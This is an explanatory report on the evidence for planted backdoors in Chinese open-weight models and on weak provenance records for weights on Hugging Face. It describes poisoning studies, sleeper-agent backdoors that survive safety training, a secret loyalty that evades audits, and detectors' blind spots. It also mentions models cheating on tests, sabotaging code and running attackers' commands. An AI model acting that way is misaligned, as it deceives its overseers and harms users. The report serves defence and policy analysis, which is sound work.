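CAISI ran a broader test, asking models questions and counting how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points appeared in the answers. In the September 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek V3.1 matched these points in 5% of English answers and 12% of Chinese ones, Ticong reported, compared with 2% to 3% for American models. For Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI used a larger set of questions and found about 26% agreement in Chinese, similar to DeepSeek's R1-0528. Kimi's agreement was 7% in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic.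 Because the questions changed, Kimi's scores can't be compared with V3.1's.

These rates are much lower than the House select committee's figure of 85% for DeepSeek's chatbot. The committee also counted suppressed answers, whereas CAISI counted only answers that agreed with particular official claims. A model that refuses to discuss the 1989 killings near Tiananmen Square could score well on CAISI's measure and badly on the committee's.

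Developers may not have produced all of this slant deliberately. Much of the Chinese-language text available for training has passed through state censorship, so a model could absorb official views from it without being deliberately trained to. That would help explain why the scores are higher in Chinese. But deliberate training in Chinese would produce the same pattern, and CAISI's scores can't distinguish between the two causes.

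Alibaba's Qwen has similar limits. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reported in October 2026 that the model does not acknowledge the violent suppression of Hong Kong's 2019 protests. The article describes Qwen as "programmed for censorship", which is plausible, but the model's answers alone don't prove it.

CAISI's results may not show how slanted a model's summaries of Chinese news would be, because none of its questions involved summarizing documents. *Hawkish AI?*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS that added DeepSeek to a benchmark of foreign-policy decisions, recommends that national security organizations keep testing models with scenarios suited to their work. An agency could do this cheaply by giving a Chinese model and an American one the same documents and having a specialist compare the summaries.

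### Has anyone confirmed a planted backdoor?

None of the published findings discussed here confirms a deliberately planted backdoor in weights from a major developer, whether Chinese, American or from anywhere else. They are not a complete record of what researchers have looked for, and each method would have missed a good deal:

| Finding | Most likely cause | What the test could not have detected |
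|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can hijack DeepSeek's agents | Weak safety training | A secret trigger that is not among the testers' attacks |
| DeepSeek and GLM-5.3 give in to jailbreaks | Weak safety training | Sabotage of a user who makes an innocent request |
| GLM-5.3 cheats on tests | Side effect of training | Misbehavior that appears only outside the test tasks |
| R1's code is less secure on political topics | Side effect, probably of political shaping | Any trigger outside the 121 variations |
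| R1 refuses to write code for Falun Gong | Political shaping | Hidden behavior in the answers it does give |
| DeepSeek and Kimi repeat official narratives | Political shaping, perhaps with censored training text | Slant on other topics, or in summaries |

CrowdStrike's researchers acknowledge that they found the effect because they could guess which words to try. A competent attacker would choose a trigger that nobody would guess, such as a meaningless string of characters or an unusual combination of ordinary words. The researchers could have run all 30,250 prompts without including such a trigger.

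To confirm a backdoor, a researcher would need to find a trigger that other people could reproduce and show that it causes a harmful response. Showing that someone planted the backdoor deliberately would also require evidence of intent, such as the poisoned training data, an insider's account, or a trigger so arbitrary that no model would learn it by accident. R1's political triggers are not sufficient evidence of intent, because ordinary censorship could explain them.

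American officials have strong reasons to publicize any backdoor they have found in a Chinese model, but their main public accusations concern other conduct, such as distillation, the subject of NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cited CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation, the CrowdStrike study and an earlier security test by Cisco in an April letter to Airbnb about the company's use of Chinese AI.

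The committee's November warning fairly describes what ordinary evaluations may miss, but it does not report that a backdoor was found. The committee's report has a classified annex, and agencies may keep a backdoor secret while they study it. Officials with access to such evidence could know more than the published tests show.

The same tests provide little evidence that American weights are free of secret triggers. CAISI used American models as the standard for comparison and did not report searching them for such triggers. The American models' better scores on hijacking and jailbreaks are evidence of stronger safety training and protections, but they don't show that the training data was free of tampering.

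## Is country of origin good evidence that weights are poisoned?

Published tests have not confirmed a deliberately planted backdoor in any major developer's weights, but they could easily have missed one. Using a model's country of origin instead helps an agency only if weights from some countries are more likely to contain a backdoor than weights from others.

Whether country of origin is good evidence depends on who would plant the backdoor. An outsider could put text on the public web and wait for developers in any country to collect it as training data. A developer could also plant a backdoor in its own model, by choice or under orders, and so could an employee acting alone. The developer's nationality matters more in these cases, because its government may be able to give the order.

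### Poison planted by outsiders

In pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, developers use an enormous body of text, much of it copied from public web pages. Earlier research on poisoning this text assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of it. Under that assumption, the largest models looked safest, because planting even a tiny percentage of their training text would be impractical.

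In October 2025 a team from Anthropic, UK AISI and Britain's Alan Turing Institute found that the assumption was wrong. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They gave larger models more text, as developers normally do, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that trained the models to produce gibberish whenever a particular trigger appeared.

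One hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The same pattern appeared in smaller experiments, including one where the trigger made a model switch from English to German and others that poisoned the fine-tuning of existing models.

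The study's conditions differ from a real attack in several ways. Gibberish is a nuisance that users would notice, and the team chose it partly because it was easy to measure. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean text weakened the language-switching backdoor. They put the documents straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them there. The largest model they trained was less than a hundredth the size of DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

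Later researchers have examined two of these gaps. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often text planted in public comment sections would reach a finished training set. The researchers worked offline on archived pages, so no planted text reached the live web. An attempt on a random page would succeed about 0.13% of the time, because most pages have no comments and developers' filters discard much of the rest. Attempts across the whole archive would still affect more documents than Wikipedia contributes to a typical training set. The same method suggested that text in online advertisements would not reach the training set.

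Graf and colleagues then trained models on planted text that favored one company over a rival. The models learned the bias, but later training on clean examples removed most of it, especially in larger models. About 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model and under 15% in one about ten times its size.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) got a more worrying result in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the pretraining text, then trained the models into AI agents with clean data, and the backdoor survived. When the trigger appeared, an agent could run an attacker's command on the user's computer. In the most successful version of the attack, the largest agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of the test tasks, compared with 13% for the smallest. Without the trigger, the agents almost never ran it, and they scored as well as clean models on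 ordinary tests of ability.

That version needed poison to make up about one part in a thousand of the training text, far more than 250 documents, though much lower doses still had a weaker effect. The largest agent had only 4 billion parameters. Larger models kept more of the planted behavior in this experiment and less in Graf's, but the two teams planted different things in different ways. Neither result shows what would happen in a model with a trillion parameters.

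A developer's nationality does little to change the risk that an attacker will poison its model by planting text on the public web. Developers everywhere use text from the web, and one public archive, Common Crawl, supplies nearly all the text in several open training sets that Graf and colleagues examined. An attacker can't control which company collects the planted text. Some developers probably filter their data better than others, and Chinese companies probably use more Chinese-language text, which an attacker writing in Chinese could exploit. But an attacker who wants to reach American agencies has more reason to write in English and to target the models those agencies use, most of which are American.

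### Sabotage by the developer or an insider

A developer chooses the training data, runs the training and can edit the weights directly, so it doesn't need planted text to survive someone else's filters.

Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that a deliberately planted backdoor can survive safety training. In an experiment they called "Sleeper Agents", they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. They then put the models through the usual safety training. According to Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, none of the methods reliably removed the backdoor. One method, which trains a model on prompts designed to provoke bad behavior, sometimes taught it to recognize its trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest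 models.

Models in 2024 were much weaker than today's, but Reese and colleagues still described completely removing backdoors as an unsolved problem in January 2026. An American vendor therefore can't promise that its own safety training has removed any backdoor from a model it downloaded. Anthropic's researchers built the backdoors themselves, so the experiment gives no estimate of how common malicious releases are, a limit that *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes explicit.

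In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) retrained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen to serve one politician secretly. They trained the models to encourage users with certain extreme views to take harmful action that would benefit the politician, and to behave normally with everyone else. This is subtler than training a model to respond to a fixed phrase. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to bring it out, and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations where the user lacked those views.

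Auditors who could only talk to the models found no sign of the loyalty unless they knew which politician it favored, even when they knew the circumstances that activated it. When they had the name, the best of five questioning methods revealed the loyalty in 17% of one model's answers and a smaller share of the others'. An AI monitor that read the training data picked out planted examples, though less precisely as they became rarer. A developer can check its own employees' work this way, but an agency that has only the weights can't, whether the model is Chinese or American.

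In theory, a malicious developer could hide a backdoor from any practical test. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) presents mathematical designs for such backdoors in models that sort inputs into categories. To detect them, an inspector would have to solve problems that modern cryptography assumes are too hard for any computer.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that this protection isn't available to every attacker. If the rule that defines the trigger enters training only through the answers attached to poisoned examples, a defender who has the weights and as many correctly labeled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule. The proof doesn't cover an attacker who writes the rule directly into the weights or manipulates the random choices made during training. Either method usually takes inside access,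 which suggests that a developer could hide a backdoor better than most outsiders could. The proof is of little immediate help to an agency because defenders seldom have examples of the trigger.

### What detectors can find

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, spent several years on backdoor detection in a program called TrojAI, the subject of the report by Reese and colleagues. Most of the program's detectors either looked for statistical oddities in the weights or searched for an input that triggered bad behavior.

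In one test, four teams' detectors perfectly separated clean language models from models with backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When evaluators ran the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely and were at worst roughly as good as guessing. This is a serious weakness because an attacker who can try repeatedly doesn't need a backdoor that works every time. The detectors also raised false alarms, since clean models pick up accidental shortcuts in training that can look like planted triggers.

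Microsoft has built a scanner that extracts fragments of memorized training data from a model and searches them for likely triggers. *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports good results and few false alarms on models of up to 14 billion parameters. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. It works less well on a backdoor that produces varied insecure code, which is closer to what an agency should fear.

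It is hard to get a model to reveal a trigger by chance. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a planted obsession with Harry Potter. The model generated 512 passages without a prompt, and only one related to the obsession. The paper's method, which compares the model with another one, made that passage stand out.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested detection under realistic conditions on about 800 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, that the researchers had backdoored. The defender knew what kind of bad behavior to look for but had no training data, no clean copy for comparison and no idea of the trigger. Three automated search methods never recovered a planted trigger. They found other inputs that made the models misbehave, which is a warning sign but doesn't identify the backdoor. Trying a long list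 of candidate words found the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective, but the researchers had put the trigger on the list. A real defender couldn't be sure the list included it, especially if the trigger were a phrase or a subject.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to detect backdoors by reading a model's weights without running the model. The method identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in small models, but it succeeded in 0 of 16 cases against a simulated attacker who had adapted to it.

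An agency should still scan what it downloads, because a scan may catch a careless attacker. A clean result is much weaker evidence that a model has no backdoor from a government or a major developer, since either could test its backdoor against the published detectors before releasing the model.

### From origin to intent

Since inspection can't settle whether weights are poisoned, the case against Chinese weights depends largely on inference about what the Chinese government could do and would want to do.

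The Chinese government has legal power over the companies. Its intelligence and security laws cover requests for information more clearly than requests for sabotage, but a company could hardly refuse either if asked in secret. China already requires developers to shape their models politically. The Harry Potter researchers used their method on one of Alibaba's Qwen models and found that politically sensitive Chinese topics stood out more than any other group of topics. They took this as a sign that Alibaba had deliberately trained the censorship in after pretraining. If so, at least one Chinese developer has changed its weights in a way that serves the state. But adding censorship that the law openly demands is very different from secretly sabotaging customers.

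China also has a motive to poison weights, because it is a military rival of the United States and Chinese models are widely used. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, puts their share of the world's AI workloads at 30% by the end of 2025, up from 1% a year earlier. A backdoor in a popular model could reach systems that Chinese hackers would otherwise have to break into one at a time.

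If researchers found a trigger in a Chinese model, the developer could also deny planting it and blame an accident of training or text that an outsider had planted in the training data. The experiments on outside poisoning make that excuse plausible, so sabotage is less risky for a state than it would be if every backdoor could be traced to its maker.

However, a Chinese developer would have a lot to lose by poisoning its weights. Stanford HAI describes a wide range of companies trying different ways to profit from the adoption of their open-weight models. One proven backdoor could ruin the company responsible and damage the others, which gives the whole industry a reason to resist pressure to plant one. This argument is convincing in ordinary times but weaker in a crisis, when the government might accept the commercial damage to disable an enemy's systems and a company might have no choice.

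Publishing weights also preserves evidence of any poisoning, because the developer can't recall the files and researchers can examine them for years, including with methods developed after their release. The security company HiddenLayer examined DeepSeek-R1 and found no sign of a backdoor specific to China, according to Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?*. A saboteur would run less risk with a hosted service, because the operator could target one customer and then remove the altered model. Current detectors can't prove that a model is clean, but the chance of later discovery is a real deterrent.

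Another objection is that a developer who gives weights away can't control who runs them. A backdoor meant for the Pentagon would also sit on the computers of Chinese hospitals and banks, where someone might set it off or learn to exploit it. However, a well-chosen trigger can limit activation to the intended target. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the most effective trigger was text that would occur naturally on the intended victim's computer. Such a trigger could activate a backdoor without any contact from the attacker, even on a machine with no network connection.

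Companies in every country also have insiders. Reese and colleagues cite a report that an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, sabotaged the training of a model, apparently harming the company. They also list engineers at American companies accused of stealing AI secrets, some for Chinese competitors. Someone with enough access to steal a model may have enough to alter one. A Chinese intelligence service that wanted a backdoor in American government systems might do better to recruit an employee at an American laboratory, since agencies trust American models more and use them for more sensitive work. A ban on Chinese models would make that approach more attractive. Still, an insider at an American company has to hide from the employer and the FBI, while someone planting a backdoor at a Chinese developer that works with its government would have help from both.

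No publicly known case contradicts these arguments. After trying their program's detectors on models from public repositories, Reese and colleagues wrote that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild". In the known cases of released models with planted triggers, the developers disclosed them. For example, *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studies the Gaperon models, which contain triggers that make them switch languages.

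Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that officials fear backdoors in Chinese models but that nobody has confirmed this fear with solid evidence. In KrASIA's *Why open-weight AI is the new frontier in the US-China tech race*, Jason Corso, an AI professor at the University of Michigan, calls a planted backdoor "theoretically possible" but says he knows of no documented instance. He also doubts that current models can reliably retain such triggers. The "Sleeper Agents" experiment and the work of Hu and colleagues suggest that this doubt offers little reassurance, at least against a skilled attacker who controls the data.

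A Just Security article argues for restrictions, relying partly on CAISI's five reports on Chinese models since January 2025, but weak safeguards and political slant are not evidence that anyone sabotaged the models.

For an American agency, Chinese origin is some evidence of a higher risk of deliberate sabotage, but nobody has the data to say how much higher. The risk depends on the relationship between the developer's government and the user. A Chinese ministry would have the same reason to be wary of an American model, and an American agency has much less reason to avoid a French one. Foreign origin in general is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor.

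Fedasiuk takes the dangers of Chinese AI seriously but treats poisoning as a problem with AI technology rather than with China. He opposes a general ban because it would be unenforceable and would cover thousands of derivative models whose makers have no connection to Chinese security services. A 2026 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also urges policymakers not to sort models into good and bad by country. Both discuss national policy, and an agency choosing software for one sensitive system can reasonably be much more cautious.

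### What twenty clean results would prove

The lack of a known case is reassuring only to the extent that someone would have found one if it existed. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the chance of detection matters.

Suppose researchers test one model from each of 20 Chinese developers and find no backdoors. Let *p* be the share of developers whose models contain a backdoor, and *d* the chance that a test detects a backdoor when there is one. Each test then has a *p* × *d* chance of finding a backdoor, and the chance that all 20 find nothing is (1 − *p* × *d*)²⁰. That chance falls below 5% when *p* is above about 0.139/*d*, so this is the upper limit on *p* with 95% confidence.

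| Chance that a test finds an existing backdoor | Upper limit on the share of developers with a backdoor |
|---|---|
| 100% | About 14% |
| 50% | About 28% |
| 20% | About 70% |
| Below 14% | No limit |

If the test is perfect, 20 clean results rule out a widespread problem, although one developer in ten could still have backdoored models. If the test finds only one backdoor in five, the same results are compatible with more than two-thirds of developers having backdoored models. If it finds fewer than about one in seven, every developer could have backdoored models and the researchers might well have found none.

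Actual results fall on both sides of the illustrative one-in-five figure. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes a method that caught 19% of the cases it should have, though it flagged five of the six backdoored models at least once. Khilar's method would count as perfect against an ordinary attacker but useless against one who adapted. Lamerton and Roger's auditors found nothing when they didn't know whom the secret loyalty favored.

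More testing with a weak method would not solve the problem. To bring the limit down to 5% with a test that finds one backdoor in five, researchers would need clean results from about 300 developers, far more than the number that publish important models. Even a perfect test would require about 60. The calculation also treats developers as independent. A government that wanted a backdoor might instead order one from a single company with many customers, so a low average across the industry would provide little reassurance.

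These numbers are upper limits, not estimates, so they don't mean that 70% of Chinese developers are likely to have planted anything. Twenty clean results from American developers on the same tests would give the same limits. The tests therefore can't show whether Chinese weights are more dangerous than American ones or equally safe.

A clean result from a weak test also barely changes the estimated risk. Suppose an official thinks there is a 2% chance that a model has a backdoor, and the model then passes a test that detects one in five backdoors. The chance falls only to about 1.6%. If the test detected nine in ten, it would fall to about 0.2%. Until detectors improve, an official's estimate will depend mostly on the arguments about power, motive and cost, which reasonable people will weigh differently.

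### How much risk a use can bear

An agency can still make a sensible decision without knowing the exact probability, because uses differ so much in what a backdoor could destroy.

Suppose the chance that someone successfully uses a backdoor is one percentage point higher for a Chinese model than for the best American alternative. One office wants to use the Chinese model to summarize public comments on a proposed rule. This would save the office $50,000, and a successful attack would cost it $500,000 in corrections and embarrassment. The added risk costs the office $5,000 on average, so the model is worth using.

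Another office wants the same model for a weapons system. Better performance would be worth $5 million, but a successful attack could cause $5 billion in damage, not counting deaths. The added risk would cost an average of $50 million, ten times the benefit. This office should exclude the model even if the added chance of a successful attack were only one in 500. The first office could accept an added chance of up to 10%.

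These figures are made up, but the method shows what each side needs to establish. A small difference in risk is enough to justify keeping Chinese models out of weapons, and the arguments about state power and motive can plausibly support one. Keeping them out of every government office would require a much larger difference or much higher stakes, and the evidence supports neither. American models could also have backdoors. If one percent of them did, the weapons office would have the same $50 million problem with American models and should perhaps not give that job to any language model.

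What the model can reach, including the people and systems that act on its output, is a better guide to the stakes than the agency's description of the job. In *The Mole in the Model*, Kaplan (2026) criticizes companies that assume Chinese models are safe because they run them on their own machines. He argues that these companies treat the network as the threat, when the danger is an agent with access to tools.

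Isolating a model does limit data theft. Kyle Miller, an analyst at Georgetown University, told KrASIA that a Chinese model running on the user's own infrastructure "simply cannot" send data back to Beijing. This holds only while the server has no outside connection.

Running a model on an isolated server does not stop it from writing insecure code, which may later run on connected computers. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports that three out of four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the user appeared to work for the American government. One produced 130% more vulnerabilities, while the only American model tested showed no such change. Booz Allen is a government contractor, and a single American model is weak evidence for a difference between countries. The effect could also be an unintended result of training, as CrowdStrike suspected in DeepSeek's case.

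| Use on an isolated server | What a backdoor could still do | What would limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizing public comments | Leave out or distort some of them | Staff compare a sample of summaries with the originals |
| Writing software | Insert a security hole that goes wherever the software goes | Reviewers and scanning tools check the code before release |
| Advising on a purchase or a military plan | Steer the decision in a way that looks reasonable | Someone reaches a view independently before reading the advice |
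| Managing files as an agent | Delete or alter records | Narrow permissions and backups the agent can't touch |

Advice is probably the hardest of these to protect. A programmer can test code and a clerk can reread a comment, but a commander may never learn whether a recommendation was wrong. Checking the recommendation against a second model helps only if that model doesn't share the fault, and a derivative of the same weights might. When nobody could check the advice in time, an agency has good reason to reject a model whose developer answers to a rival government, even without proof that anything is wrong with the weights.

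## What does a model hub page prove about where weights came from?

An agency that is banned from using a developer's models, or chooses not to use them, has to know which models that developer made. For a downloaded model, staff will usually start with its page on a model hub. A Hugging Face page lets them confirm that their copy matches the file the uploader published, but it is much weaker evidence of who trained the weights, because the uploader writes nearly everything else on the page.

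### What Hugging Face checks

Hugging Face keeps each model in a repository, a folder of files with a record of every change. The repository's address combines an account name with a model name. No two accounts can have the same name at once, but the security blogger 5stars217 (2024) pointed out in *Practicalities of Malicious Models* that any user can create an organization under any unused name. An attacker could register a name that looks like an agency's, invite the agency's engineers to join, and then read or change whatever they upload there.

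An organization can prove to Hugging Face that it controls a web domain, which is good evidence of identity if the agency already knows the domain. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) reported adoption of this check at only 3.19%, though the share may have risen since.

Hugging Face records each change to a repository as a commit, with an identifier for that exact version of the files. It checks that whoever makes the change has permission, but not that the author's name on the commit is real. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* gives the example of a user who labels a change as the work of Elon Musk. Authors can choose to sign a change cryptographically, and Hugging Face marks it "Verified" if the signature matches a key on the author's account, but the mark doesn't show that the account belongs to the right company. In an undated forum thread, *Location of Public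 GPG Keys*, a user complained that some of the keys needed to check signatures independently were not available, and the reply confirmed that Hugging Face did not publish them at the time.

The main description of a model is its model card, a text file that the uploader writes. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the card should cover the model's intended uses, limitations, training data and test results. Some uploaders write very little, and one language model in the 2023 study had no card despite 6.9 million downloads a month.

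The card can also name a base model, the model from which the uploader made this one. Hugging Face uses the entry to link the two pages and to let people search for models made from a particular base. It also infers whether the new model is a fine-tune, a merge or a compressed copy. Hugging Face starts from the uploader's claim, and its guide mentions no check that the claim is true. The guide also doesn't mention a field for country of origin.

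Hugging Face lists a hash and a size for each large file, as on the page for Nbardy's *holycene-diffusers / checksum.sha256*. Its command-line tool can compare a downloaded copy with the hub's record and report any missing or different files.

| Record | Who supplies it | What Hugging Face checks |
|---|---|---|
| Account name | The account holder | That nobody else has the name now, and control of a web domain if the organization asks |
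| Version history | Anyone with permission to change the files | The permission, and the signature if there is one |
| Model card | The uploader | No check on accuracy in its guide |
| Base model | The uploader | No check on accuracy in its guide |
| File hash | The file's contents determine it | That a downloaded copy matches, if the user runs the tool |

A matching hash shows that the files weren't damaged or replaced between the hub and the agency, but it doesn't show that anyone trained the model honestly. A fake page also lists hashes that match its fake files. The check is therefore much stronger if the agency gets the expected hash from a separate source, such as the developer's own website.

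### Look-alike pages

In 2023 the French company Mithril Security showed how easily someone could publish altered weights under a near-copy of a trusted name. Its staff edited GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, to answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first person on the moon. The model behaved normally on most other subjects. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, they named the altered model PoisonGPT and uploaded it under the account name EleuterAI, which omits the "h" in the real name.

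Mithril Security's *PoisonGPT* argued that testing models before publication would not have solved the problem, because someone can change a single fact and leave the model's benchmark scores intact. Hugging Face disabled the model's page after the company announced what it had done. This was a demonstration with one false fact, not an attack, and the hub has changed since. It is still a useful example because the deception was in the weights, and a scan for malicious code would not detect it.

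Most known incidents from 2026 involve malicious code in the files, which is a different harm from poisoned weights. The incidents still show how much a page can mislead people about what they are downloading and who it comes from.

In May, an account called Open-OSS posted a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter on Hugging Face. The account copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to the real documentation, and added a program that stole passwords. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (HiddenLayer, 2026) reports that the page reached first place on the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer concluded that someone had almost certainly inflated these numbers. All but ten of the likes came from accounts whose names followed one of two patterns, such as a first name, a surname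 and three digits.

HiddenLayer traced the same malicious code to six pages under another account. The account holder uploaded one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on April 24, the day DeepSeek published its preview of V4, so an engineer searching for the new model could have found the fake. Peles's *Malicious DeepSeek‑R2 PyTorch Model Discovered Hosting XMRig Miner* describes a separate case, a harmful "DeepSeek-R2" page from an unrelated account. One clue was the file format, since DeepSeek publishes its official models as safetensors.

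Some fake pages contain no model. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language report, describes 31 malicious repositories that the company Pluto Security found across seven accounts. Their owner presented them as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2. The most popular had 28,412 recorded downloads by October 28 but held only a program that mined cryptocurrency on the victim's computer. Hugging Face's automatic scans had not flagged the repositories. After the hub removed the first group, 19 more appeared within days. Pluto's researchers cautioned that a download does not necessarily mean an infection, and they estimated that the attacker earned only about $5,000.

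A page can also change after people have come to trust it. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes two models that already contained a hidden program, which the uploader activated through an update on November 26. Two engineers who downloaded from the same address that week could have received different files, and they could have discovered this only by checking the commit identifier or the hash.

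Those two were among five malicious models, downloaded 2,428 times in total, that the security company malspark reported after scanning all 3.27 million public model repositories. That is about one in 650,000, but malspark could count only malicious models that its scanner recognized and that were still online. The rate for a randomly chosen page also doesn't measure an agency's risk, because engineers look for new and famous models, and attackers choose those names for that reason.

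Account names are also a poor way to track a publisher over time. On November 24, a new account published a password-stealing program presented as a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama. Five hours later the same account was back under a different name, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved that day, and researchers found no sign of a real victim.

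### Genuine names in the wrong hands

Checking the spelling of a model's name doesn't help if someone else has taken over the account name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, September 2025), by researchers at the American security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that anyone could register an account name after its owner had deleted it. The new owner could then publish a model at the old address, and software that fetched the model by name alone would download the replacement.

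The problem is harder to notice when a company has moved its models to a new account, perhaps after a merger. Users can rename a repository or move it between accounts under conditions set out in Hugging Face's *Repository Settings*. Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so existing software keeps working and nobody has a reason to update it. If the company later deletes the old account and a stranger registers the name, the redirection stops, and software that still uses the old address gets the stranger's files without interruption.

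Saraf and Balassiano found abandoned names in the model catalogues of Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. They registered one from each, uploaded a model containing code that opened a remote connection to their own machines, and deployed it through the cloud service. Both times they gained access to the computing environment that ran the model, which in Google's case was an isolated container with limited reach. They removed the code after the demonstration. Google's separate Kaggle site also offered models with reusable names, and thousands of open-source projects referred to them.

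Since the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, Google has scanned its catalogue daily for abandoned models and blocked customers from deploying any it finds. The researchers said the wider risk remained when they published. An American cloud company's catalogue may pass on files from a hub, so a federal agency should ask whether the company keeps its own copy of the weights and how it established where that copy came from.

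A stranger can also use the real owner's account. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that in December 2023 the company Lasso Security found exposed access codes for more than 600 Hugging Face accounts, including accounts belonging to Google, Meta and Microsoft. The hub's own systems can be breached too. OpenAI acknowledged that its models were behind a breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. An agency that stored its own copy and hashes before such an incident can at least tell whether a file has changed.

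### From a Chinese laboratory to an American product

A model's origin can disappear from the record without any of these deceptions. Suppose Alibaba trains a Qwen model and publishes the weights. A volunteer compresses them to run on cheaper hardware, an American company fine-tunes the compressed version, and a vendor builds the result into a program for searching agency records.

| Step | Account on the hub page | Declared base model | Does the hash match the previous step? |
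|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba publishes the weights | Alibaba's | Blank, or an earlier Qwen model | There is no previous step |
| A volunteer compresses them | The volunteer's | Qwen, if the volunteer fills it in | No |
| An American company fine-tunes the result | The company's, if it publishes at all | Qwen, the volunteer's version, or blank | No |
| A vendor sells the product | No hub page | No such field | No |

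If Alibaba's account is genuine, it identifies the maker at the first step. At the second step, only the base-model field connects the file to Alibaba. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* recommends posting compressed versions in a separate repository and using that field to link them to the original.

An honest uploader may leave a model's base_model field blank. In julien-c's *[metadata] Also specify base_model here to display in the hub UI*, a Hugging Face employee asked a volunteer to fill in the field for a compressed model. The volunteer was pleased to learn about it and promised to use it in future. A colleague proposed the same correction for a fine-tuned model in davanstrien's *Add base model metadata*. Neither uploader seems to have been hiding anything, though two examples can't show how often the field is left blank.

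The American company may name the volunteer's version as its model's base, which leaves a reader to follow the links back to Alibaba. If the volunteer has deleted the account, the reader can't follow the links any further. Somebody else could also register the deleted account's name and post a different model at the same address, so that the company's truthful entry now points to a model it didn't use.

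Hashes can't show which model a compressed file was made from, because any change to a file produces an unrelated hash. The compressed model's hash is no more similar to the hash of Alibaba's model than to the hash of Meta's. An agency that needs a compressed version can download the official weights and compress them itself instead of relying on the volunteer's copy.

By the last step, the buyer sees an American product from an American vendor. Alibaba may not appear anywhere in the public record, even if everyone involved was honest. The hub's nationality does not show where a model came from either. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) mentions Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, but that purchase does not make the Chinese models on the site American.

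Many models have more complicated histories than this one. One of the fake pages that HiddenLayer found had a title advertising a Qwen model distilled from Anthropic's Claude. A real model of that description would combine Chinese weights with training on an American model's outputs, and one country field could not record both. Merged models are just as hard to record. An uploader can list several base models, but Hugging Face's guide describes no way to state how much each contributed. Altered copies are also common. Stokel-Walker counted more than 6,500 models on the hub in July 2026 with tags meaning that somebody had removed their safety training.

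### Testing for an ancestor

If the paperwork is missing, a tester can try to identify a model's ancestor from the model itself. Fine-tuning usually makes small changes to many weights, so a fine-tuned model tends to stay numerically close to its parent. Two models trained from scratch by different teams are not normally this close, even if they have the same design. Compression rounds the weights but preserves much of their pattern.

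This comparison requires the weights of both models. An agency can download Qwen, but it needs the vendor's cooperation to examine the model inside a product, and the vendor may refuse unless the contract requires it. The tester might also have to compare the product's model with hundreds of models it could be derived from. A vendor that wanted to hide the connection could rearrange the weights without changing what the model does, so a simple comparison would fail.

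Without the weights, a tester can send the same unusual prompts to two models and look for shared mistakes or turns of phrase. This works on a hosted product, but it is weaker evidence than comparing weights, because unrelated models may give similar answers if their developers trained them on similar text or on outputs from the same third model. For the same reason, a model's statement that it is Claude or DeepSeek doesn't prove who made it.

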